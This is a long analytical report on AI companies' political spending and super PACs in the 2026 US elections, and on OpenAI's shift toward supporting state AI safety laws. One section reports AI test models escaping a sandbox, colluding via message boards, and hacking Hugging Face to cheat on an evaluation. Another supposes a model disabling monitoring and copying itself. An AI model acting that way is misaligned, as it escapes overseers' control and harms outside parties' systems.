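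Brockman had his own reason to stop, since he had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. But the message suggests that he also cared a lot about the damage to OpenAI. If he weighed the company's interests when he decided to stop, it's hard to believe he ignored them when he started. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

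Brockman never announced the change publicly, so from June to September, candidates who feared Leading the Future could have believed that another $25 million was coming.

The gift remains the Brockmans' own. OpenAI is responsible for Lehane's part in creating the network and for letting the confusion last so long, but the evidence doesn't show that it chose the network's targets. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Inc. that executives' gifts "can pose a serious risk to a company". He thinks boards should consider that risk when a gift overlaps with the company's interest in regulation. OpenAI's board could have asked Brockman not to give until he no longer held a senior post.

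### What Anthropic's $40 million paid for

Anthropic made two gifts to Public First Action from company funds and announced both, so they are clearly the company's own. It is unclear how much they helped the network's election campaigns.

When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it didn't mention any restriction on how the money could be used. It complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" on the other side and that few groups were mobilising "people and politicians". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as going to candidates. In April, however, a spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred the money from influencing "federal elections".

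In July, Anthropic wrote that neither gift could go towards electing anyone to "federal, state, or local office", which is broader than the spokesperson's wording. The terms may have covered state and local races from the beginning, or Anthropic may have widened them later. Publishing the two grant agreements would show which is true, and whether the money could pay for ads that praise a member of Congress without asking for votes.

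Public First benefited from the confusion. Transformer argues that Anthropic's apparent backing made the group look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, which may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted stronger rules. Anthropic did not correct that impression for about two months. OpenAI had similarly stayed silent when congressional offices mistook Leading the Future's views for its own. Anthropic's silence made its preferred side look stronger, while OpenAI's left people thinking it held views it now says it doesn't.

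### How much other money did the gifts free?

Anthropic's gifts may have freed other money for campaigns, depending on what the nonprofit Public First Action would have done without them. If it had planned to spend $30 million of unrestricted money on education, for example, Anthropic's $40 million could have covered that work and freed the full $30 million for campaigns. If it would not have done the education work without Anthropic, the gifts freed no money for campaigns.

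The gifts may also have raised the legal limit on the group's political spending by about half their value, because the limit is roughly half of the group's total spending. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports the amount raised as of 30 June, when Anthropic had given $20 million, so other donors had given about $60 million. If the group spent only that $60 million, it could put up to about $30 million into politics. If it also spent $40 million from Anthropic on education, its total spending would be $100 million and the limit would rise to about $50 million.

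Public First Action sent $24.3 million to its super PACs, below even the lower limit in this example, so on those figures it didn't need Anthropic's money to make the transfers legal. But the limit depends on what the group has spent, so it may have needed the extra education spending if it had left much of the other donors' money unspent.

Anthropic's gifts could have freed at most $24.3 million for the super PACs, because that is all the nonprofit sent them. It would therefore be wrong to count Anthropic's $40 million as election spending alongside the Brockmans' $25 million, or to count its contribution to the election work as zero. Public First Action could narrow the range by publishing how much unrestricted money it spent on education before and after each gift.

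### Amodei and other Anthropic donors

Amodei gave his $1 million to Public First a few weeks after Anthropic disclosed that its own gift could not be used to influence federal elections. His money could therefore pay for work that the company's could not. As chief executive, he speaks for Anthropic on policy, and the company was already funding the super PAC's parent organisation. Anthropic has not published a statement like OpenAI's separating the company from the gift.

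The views behind Amodei's gift are therefore easier to connect to Anthropic than the views behind the Brockmans' gift are to OpenAI. But Amodei gave much less. He supplied about 3 per cent of the outside money in Public First's super PACs, while the Brockmans supplied a third of Leading the Future's. Lehane also helped create Leading the Future, whereas there is no public evidence that Anthropic's policy staff helped plan Amodei's gift.

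Four other Anthropic employees gave Public First $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed. On 12 June the super PAC sent $2 million to its Democratic arm, whose main project was supporting Bores. Because the gifts came within four days, they were probably a response to an appeal. No public evidence shows that Anthropic organised the appeal, and the company's rapid growth had made many of its early employees rich enough to make gifts of this size. Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000 to each of Public First's party arms, and those gifts clearly cannot be attributed to Meta.

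Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that Brown had not previously given to Republicans and began doing so while Anthropic was trying to win favour with the Trump administration. The timing suggests a connection, but the fund works on far more than AI. The same caution applies to the Brockmans' separate $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, although a gift a hundred times larger is more likely to affect how an administration treats the donor's company.

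| Gift | Whose funds | Who advised | Did the company disown it? | Best attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million to Leading the Future | The firm's and its founders' | a16z's head of government affairs, in early talks | No | a16z |
| The Brockmans, $25 million to Leading the Future | Their own | OpenAI's head of global affairs, in early talks | Yes, after almost nine months | Personal, with a strong link to OpenAI |
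| Meta, $65 million to its own committees | Meta's | Not applicable | No | Meta |
| Anthropic, $40 million to Public First Action | Anthropic's | Not applicable | No, but it barred election use | Anthropic, for policy work |
| Amodei, $1 million to Public First | His own | No company adviser known | No | Personal, with a strong link to Anthropic |
| Other Anthropic staff, $2.4 million to Public First's super PACs | Their own | No company adviser known | No | Personal |
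| OpenAI staff, over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance | Their own | No company adviser known | Yes, under its general policy | Personal |
| Brown, $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund | His own | No company adviser known | No | Personal, with a weak link to Anthropic |

### Whose views did the networks promote?

The largest donor doesn't always determine what a group says. Until the spring of 2026, Leading the Future's message closely matched a16z's. Build American AI then supported Illinois's SB 315, while warning that its audits could become "politicized or ineffective". Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars against Bores, who co-wrote it. OpenAI supported both laws, while the American Innovators Network, another group backed by a16z, opposed them.

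Transformer noticed that the network had moved towards OpenAI's position and away from that of its largest donor. This could mean that Brockman or OpenAI had more influence than the company admits, or that the network's leaders saw how popular AI safeguards had become. The legislatures had already passed both laws when the leaders endorsed them, so the network gave up little by doing so. Leading the Future also kept paying for ads that supported opponents of strict regulation, and most of its donors' money went to these ads.

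Public First's message has been steadier, and the aims Anthropic described for the group in February closely matched Anthropic's own policies. But if the restriction on Anthropic's gifts worked as the company says, other people paid for the ads. A few million dollars came from named individuals, but most of the money came from donors whom Public First Action has chosen not to identify. These donors may share Anthropic's views on AI, but they may also have financial interests in AI regulation that voters don't know about.

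## Where the super PACs spent and what it achieved

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, the assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. Bores lost in June to another supporter of the act.

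### The Bores primary

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that all the pro-safety super PACs together spent $19 million for Bores. By either count, Bores's side had much more AI money than his opponents.

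Leading the Future's first ad attacked Bores over the RAISE Act. Its later ads focused on other subjects, including his past work for Palantir, a data company that contracts with the immigration agency ICE, for which the network attacked him. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites this primary as an example of ads unrelated to their sponsor's industry. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* describes the two networks' ads in the earliest primaries as "about everything except AI".

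Changing the subject made sense, because an ad that accused a candidate of regulating AI could easily have helped him. In an NBC poll in March, 57 per cent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act, and candidates often rise from single digits with $15 million of advertising behind them, so the backlash may not explain all of his rise. But Bores also said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

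It is hard to infer what voters thought of AI regulation from the result, because someone who wanted strict AI laws could have voted for either man. Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher was also the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him.

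Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, but the race still produced a congressman who favours AI safety laws. The group didn't publicly celebrate Bores's defeat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Public First had failed too. He told Rogelberg that it had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Winning primaries that were already safe

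Leading the Future did much better elsewhere. CNBC reported that by the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, two were still awaiting theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

Both networks mostly backed favourites, so these records are less impressive than they look. If each of Leading the Future's 26 candidates whose results are known had a 90 per cent chance of winning without help, about 23 or 24 would be expected to win. At 95 per cent, the expected number is almost 25, and 25 actually won.

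A super PAC's win rate depends heavily on which races it chooses. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that candidates backed by the crypto super PAC Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A spokesman combined the two groups into a success rate of about 92 per cent.

The effect of spending in the Texas primaries in March is harder to judge. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races "were never close". Even if so, a large advertising advantage can keep a race from becoming close. American Mission paid for nearly half of the ads supporting Gober, according to The Texas Tribune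 (2026), so its money may well have helped him. Its ad for him did not mention AI.

American Mission also reported three payments in late March, totalling about $687,000, for Clay Fuller, who won in Georgia's 14th district, according to Transformer's tracker. Public First's side also had an early success with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. She is one of only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from groups that want tighter AI rules, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

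### November

The table lists the main general election results in races that drew AI money. Some of that money went to a candidate's primary rather than the November campaign.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
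| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
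| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races, by Gage's count. The South Carolina race was by far the most expensive. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" and ran ads accusing her opponent of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Graham had received far more AI industry money than any other candidate, which may have made the attack more believable.

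North Carolina is a weaker example of failure. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists Leading the Future's spending there as support for Buckhout in her primary, which she won. The heavy spending in the autumn came from Guardrails Alliance, which opposed her.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A week before the vote it had spent only $7.4 million, although it had recently reported $34 million in cash. Sledge found that 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The network may also have been saving for 2028, but if it had been confident that its ads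 won votes, it would probably have bought more while control of Congress was at stake.

One of its few wins outside a safe seat was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat. His Republican opponent, Scott Singer, had Public First's backing.

The Democrats Public First backed won, including Rutinel, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Scott Wiener in California. Its Republicans lost, except for Ricketts, including Marques, Singer, and two Texas candidates, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer. Public First had little to do with Ricketts's victory, since the crypto industry spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

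The network called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own Republicans lost on the same night.

### State races

Meta had by far the largest fund for state legislative elections, the ones that bear most directly on state AI laws. By late June it had spent $1.9 million, only about 3 per cent of its $65 million. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), a tracker that includes state filings, had recorded $1.6 million of this by 6 March, from Meta's Texas and Illinois groups.

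Most of the legislators elected in November take office in January 2027, too late to have voted on the three existing safety laws. Money spent on these elections could therefore have affected the laws only by frightening sitting legislators or by electing people who will amend the laws later. Amendment is a realistic threat, since New York rewrote the RAISE Act within a year of passing it.

Chenoweth (2026) reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that groups on both sides of the regulation debate were spending to influence state campaigns, as Meta was. AI money also supported Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). A governor can veto a safety bill, as Newsom did in 2024, so winning one governor's race may matter as much to a company as winning several legislative seats.

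In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and says he will keep working on AI policy. His victory shows that a Republican could defy both the administration and the industry and still win in a conservative state, though one state Senate race is limited evidence.

### Why the totals differ

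Transformer's tracker put AI super PAC spending at $72.3 million on 6 November, while Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, put it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First says its network alone spent more than $63 million. These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things.

Both trackers count independent expenditures that super PACs report to the FEC. Citation Needed's *Elections*, which is part of White's tracker, covers only federal races and lists direct gifts to candidates separately. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a similar method, with an automated check for new filings every six hours. Neither total therefore includes Meta's state spending or nonprofit ads about AI policy that don't call for anyone's election or defeat.

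Most of the $6.7 million gap seems to come from Leading the Future. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in campaign spending by the network, while Transformer counts $27.9 million for the whole "pro-innovation" side. Figures for spending for Graham in South Carolina also differ, from $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker to nearly $4.1 million in White, $4.5 million in Rouhandeh and $4.8 million in Stan.

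Transformer must count more on the other side than White does, or the gap would be even larger. The trackers could reasonably disagree about a group such as You Can Push Back, which is funded by a crypto billionaire but campaigns mainly on AI.

At least $18.6 million of Public First's $63 million must be something other than independent expenditures, most likely the nonprofit's education campaigns, lobbying and running costs. Transformer counts $44.4 million in independent expenditures for all pro-safety groups combined, including Guardrails Alliance and others outside Public First's network. Adding up the spending of each group in the network would also count transferred money more than once. If the nonprofit gives $1 million to a super PAC, which passes it to a sister PAC that buys ads, the three groups together report $3 million in payments for $1 million of advertising.

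The totals can also mislead because ad purchases can appear in the filings months before donations do. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* showed that Public First's super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. Both trackers' totals predate the post-election filings, due on 3 December, which should supply some of the missing late spending and corrections.

The choice of tracker also affects which side seems to have spent more. In early April, Transformer counted $8.15 million in spending by pro-innovation groups and $3.56 million by pro-safety groups, but by November its count showed pro-safety groups well ahead. The two sides' spending looks much closer in White's figures. Leading the Future's $37.6 million leaves at most $41.4 million of her total for all other groups, including others on the industry's side.

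### How much the Democratic wave explains

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans and won control of Congress. Any group that backed Republicans in competitive races was likely to see most of them lose, regardless of its ads or spending.

Public First's results are the best evidence that party mattered much more in these races than the network's money or its candidates' views on AI. The network backed candidates in both parties because it wanted both to support AI safeguards, but its Republicans did far worse than its Democrats. If money or views on AI had decided the races, its Republicans should have done nearly as well.

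Republicans Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York also lost their seats. Citation Needed lists both among candidates in races with no tracked AI super PAC spending. AI companies and executives had given directly to both campaigns, but in much smaller amounts.

Newsweek finds a stronger role for AI. It scored members of Congress on their AI records and reported that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were "boosters". But that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won similar seats. If 85 per cent of all Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, about 13 of 15 losers would be boosters even if their AI records had no effect on the results. Newsweek also published the morning after the election, before many close races had been called.

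Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another group that attacks the industry's allies, appear to have a perfect record, with all 11 of their targets defeated. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten separate targets. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so a Democratic wave doesn't explain his defeat, but one race can't show that Guardrails Alliance caused it.

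White calculates that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. About $64 million of that went to the crypto industry's campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, so the total is also a poor measure of the AI groups' losses.

A fair test would compare candidates who had AI money with similar candidates who didn't. A researcher could take all the Republicans in districts that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups in October and measure how far each fell below the party's previous result there. If candidates with and without Leading the Future's support both fell by an average of six points, the money probably made little difference. The comparison would also have to account for the other side's spending, and because there were only three competitive races to examine, it could detect only a very large effect. The primaries offer more cases,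 but a researcher would need polls from before the ads started to know who was already winning.

Voters cared about AI in some form. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Blue Rose Research had earlier found that AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues, so its importance either grew quickly or depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats. However, people may vote against a data centre because of its effects on local electricity, water and land, and have no opinion on whether a developer should publish a safety framework.

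### Did the money frighten lawmakers?

A super PAC can lose an election and still get what it wants if other politicians try to avoid becoming its next target. Kovacevich thinks this was much of the purpose of the spending. In his account, Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted legislators to know that it would defend them.

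By July, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing candidates, nearly all of it against Bores. Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost to a candidate who had co-sponsored it, but state legislators thinking of running for Congress might remember only that he lost.

New York's RAISE Act is the most plausible example of the threat of super PAC spending helping to weaken a law. Governor Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, signed the act a few months after the super PAC Leading the Future launched, on the understanding that the legislature would weaken it. But lobbying had helped to weaken California's SB 1047 before any AI super PAC existed, so lobbying could easily explain what happened in New York too. No public evidence shows that Hochul or any legislator changed a vote or a bill because of the super PAC.

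Later events mostly suggest that the spending did not deter lawmakers from regulating AI. Illinois passed a stricter law than New York's after months of AI election spending, including some by Meta in Illinois. Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits and emergency orders, a month after Bores lost. Wiener, who had written more AI safety legislation than Bores, won a seat in Congress.

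Legislators' fear of an ad campaign would be hard to see in the public record, because its main effect might be bills that nobody introduces. Researchers could look for it by comparing state legislators who planned to run for Congress with colleagues who didn't. It would be fairly good evidence of fear if those planning to run stopped sponsoring AI safety bills after the attacks on Bores began, while their colleagues continued. Dated drafts and interviews with legislative staff would help distinguish this fear from persuasion by a lobbyist.

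By early October, a month before the general election, Sam Altman had concluded that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presents this as an admission. The remark was also convenient for Altman, since it distanced OpenAI from a network that its president had helped to fund. He was right about the Bores race, and the November results further supported his view, but neither shows whether the spending led any legislator to quietly drop a bill.

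Leading the Future, which has more than $20 million left, says it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 will be the real test. White argues that crypto's leverage in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that the industry's defeats have weakened that fear. The same is probably true of AI, at least for politicians who judge by the competitive races rather than the overall win rate.

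## Why OpenAI came to support stronger state laws in 2026

By the time Altman said in October 2026 that the industry's election spending wasn't working, OpenAI had changed what it wanted from state governments. In August 2025, the company had asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of most state duties. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. On 9 September, it endorsed four more California bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

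OpenAI announced its support for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 on 3 June, several weeks before its own models caused a security breach in late July. The breach can therefore be at most part of the reason OpenAI came to support stronger state laws.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, and in August its staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Anthropic and Meta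 disclosed similar breakouts within days of the hack, according to Constantin.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. State officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if the incident causes harm. The industry had helped create this gap. The 2025 California Assembly committee analysis shows that Wiener limited some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm, among other changes he made to satisfy opponents.

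SB 1047 would probably have covered the breach, because it would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. In 2024, eight California members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it.

That argument was much harder to make after July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told KQED that the breach was "the first very big example" of a model breaking out of its test environment. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote Illinois's SB 315, called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, they asked the leading laboratories to agree to slow down, with outside verification, until safety research caught up.

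Less than a month after the breach, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

### What OpenAI asked for and what California did

In an August LinkedIn post, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

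OpenAI wanted the monitoring to look specifically for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. In September Lehane added that developers should have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. He also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still deciding which ones.

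OpenAI's definition would not cover a case in which a model in training escaped its sandbox, turned off the developer's monitoring software and copied itself to another of the developer's own servers, because the model would not have broken into anyone else's systems. But state officials worried about loss of control would want to know about exactly this sort of failure.

OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislature's session ended for the year, and legislators did not change SB 53. Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), in which he told two state agencies to recommend changes to California's safety laws by 16 November. The resulting report came out on 18 November.

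| Subject | OpenAI's requests, August and September | What Newsom told agencies to consider, September | State recommendations, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | Developers monitor them for serious incidents | Independent verifiers work inside the laboratories | Independent testing at every stage |
| Incident reports | Written notice to outside victims of a hack | Reports on a range of loss-of-control incidents | Expanded incident reporting |
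| Containment | Stronger cybersecurity throughout development | A "kill switch" that outsiders check regularly | Verified containment plans, and state power to order an emergency shutdown |
| Who must comply | The few laboratories with the most capable models | Large frontier developers, for the onsite checks | All AI companies, for the baseline standards |
| Self-improving AI | Governments agree on when development should slow or stop | Nothing specific | State power to cap its development and use |

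Newsom went further than OpenAI on nearly every subject. His order mentioned that company leaders had invited stricter regulation, so OpenAI's request, though the legislature didn't adopt it, may have made it easier for him to act. He had other reasons too, including apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons, which the order cites.

None of the November recommendations is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on them when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A campaign called AI Special Session wants Newsom to recall the legislature before then. It also wants an immediate cap on using AI to develop new AI, a step the state's report advises against for now.

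### The four bills OpenAI endorsed

| Bill | What it does | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up state certification of independent organisations that assess AI for safety risks | Signed in September; the state must publish its application rules by May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence | Signed in September; the state must complete its first steps by December 2027 |
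| SB 1119 | Requires companion chatbots to have age checks, parental controls and other protections for children | Signed on 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Makes companies that sell synthetic DNA, and makers of the equipment, follow screening standards | Signed on 30 September |

Lehane didn't say which of the four bills OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse. SB 813 and AB 1405 are the most likely because legislators introduced both in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) is a bill analysis for a July 2025 hearing, more than a year before OpenAI's endorsement.

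All four bills had passed the legislature by the time OpenAI published its endorsements, so the endorsements could only influence whether Newsom signed them. That still had some value, since Newsom has vetoed prominent AI bills. OpenAI's support for SB 813 put the company at odds with much of its industry. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* lists tech trade associations as opponents. It describes the bill's assessors as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum.

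### Negotiating the chatbot law

SB 1119 shows most clearly how OpenAI negotiated, though it is a children's safety law rather than a frontier safety law. Supporters call it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him.

Newsom vetoed an earlier chatbot bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan blamed the tech industry's lobbying for the veto in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). A year later, she was one of three SB 1119 authors who worked with Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy.

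In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who recalled "moments of intense negotiation" but couldn't disclose the disputed points. OpenAI told Forlini that its role was to teach policymakers how its models work and how chatbots differ from social media.

In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill and approved of the bill's authors' efforts to preserve "responsible uses of memory", the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. It also hoped for "opportunities to improve key provisions" while the state implemented the law. The company had probably argued for keeping memory and still wanted other changes.

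Memory could help a chatbot notice that a teenager's distress is getting worse, as OpenAI argues, but it could also deepen the emotional dependence that the law tries to prevent. California publishes every version of a bill, so a researcher could judge whether OpenAI improved or weakened this one on memory by checking what earlier drafts would have prohibited. Only the companies' private comments would show who asked for each change.

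The final law is still demanding. A company can be liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against outputs such as sexual material, emotional manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI's letter also backed independent audits and limits on advertising to children. OpenAI may have supported the bill only because it was softened, but its support did not require removing the most expensive parts.

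### What the other developers did

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were "equally involved" in the SB 1119 talks. This is OpenAI's description of its rivals, and it doesn't show that any of them wanted a stronger bill. The spokesperson did not mention Microsoft or xAI.

Constantin called OpenAI the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not known to have made a similar request since. Meta is the most useful comparison because, like OpenAI, it had disclosed a breakout. If such an incident were enough to change a company's policy, Meta's should have changed too, although its incident may have been less serious.

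Anthropic had to change its position less than OpenAI did, because it had already decided that transparency laws were not enough. Its proposal in Massachusetts was stricter than anything OpenAI requested in August. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), Amodei called in September for the industry to slow AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

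But Anthropic also negotiated its way out of SB 1119, arguing that it doesn't allow users under 18. That is a reasonable argument against having to build features for teenagers, but a weaker one against age checks, because a company that bans minors still needs to identify them.

### Six explanations

OpenAI's own explanation is that its models became much more capable. Five others are plausible, and several could be true at once.

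| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capabilities | OpenAI supports rules on the abilities that improved, even if they slow its own work | Dated test results and policy drafts from before June |
| The July breach | OpenAI asks for rules on the kind of incident it had | Any drafts of the August request from before the breach |
| Staff pressure | OpenAI changes its policy soon after employees protest | Internal messages about state laws |
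| Lawsuits | OpenAI moves furthest on harms that people have sued over, and tries to limit its liability | Its comments on drafts of SB 1119 |
| Public opinion | Developers move together as alarm rises, and lose interest when it falls | Their positions once AI is out of the news |
| Shaping a national standard | OpenAI supports state laws that resemble one another and resists unusual ones | Its response to California's proposals in 2027 |

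Lehane points to AI's growing capabilities, citing Astra and new research showing that AI agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The pause in work on Astra supports his explanation because it delayed OpenAI's own research. AB 1864 also fits, since screening DNA orders becomes more important if AI makes it easier to design a pathogen. But better hacking ability has little to do with protecting teenagers from chatbots, and OpenAI backed the three state safety laws in June, before it announced Astra's results. It may have known by then where its models were heading, and dated internal tests could show whether it did.

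The Hugging Face hack explains the contents of the August request very well. The request covers loss of control only when it involves breaking into another organisation's systems. Someone writing a general rule would be unlikely to limit it that way, but someone writing just after the hack might.

A less flattering explanation is that the law would have burdened OpenAI less than some rivals. By September OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring of models in training and evaluation, so the law would mostly have required it to continue. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and rivals that hadn't built them would have had to catch up. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. In 2025, OpenAI had made much the same argument about the cost of state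 rules to startups.

OpenAI wants frontier rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, which makes Kimura's point about small companies weaker than it looks. The burden would fall mainly on large rivals with poor monitoring, giving OpenAI an advantage. SB 53 gave Anthropic a similar advantage, and in both cases the public benefits if the required practice is a good one.

**Staff pressure.** Staff pressure fits the June dates better than any other explanation, because OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act within weeks of the tense staff meeting about Leading the Future. Employees were angry that OpenAI's president had helped pay for attacks on the law's author, and endorsing the law was an obvious way to answer them. However, the known protests were about the super PAC, and no public message shows staff asking for the August changes or the four bills.

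Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, and a year later OpenAI supported a law named after him. A company facing such a case has good reason to show that it takes children's safety seriously, and it might also prefer a written standard to having a jury decide what it should have done. But OpenAI had already worked with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media on a similar measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so its position on children's safety was changing before SB 1119 passed. Lawsuits over chatbots also don't explain why OpenAI wanted independent assessors for frontier models.

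**Public opinion.** Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation in early September increased that alarm. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 before the resignation, so public alarm explains its September paper better than its August request. Public alarm also doesn't explain why OpenAI moved further than Google or Meta, which faced the same public. However, OpenAI had more to lose because its models had carried out the best-known hack.

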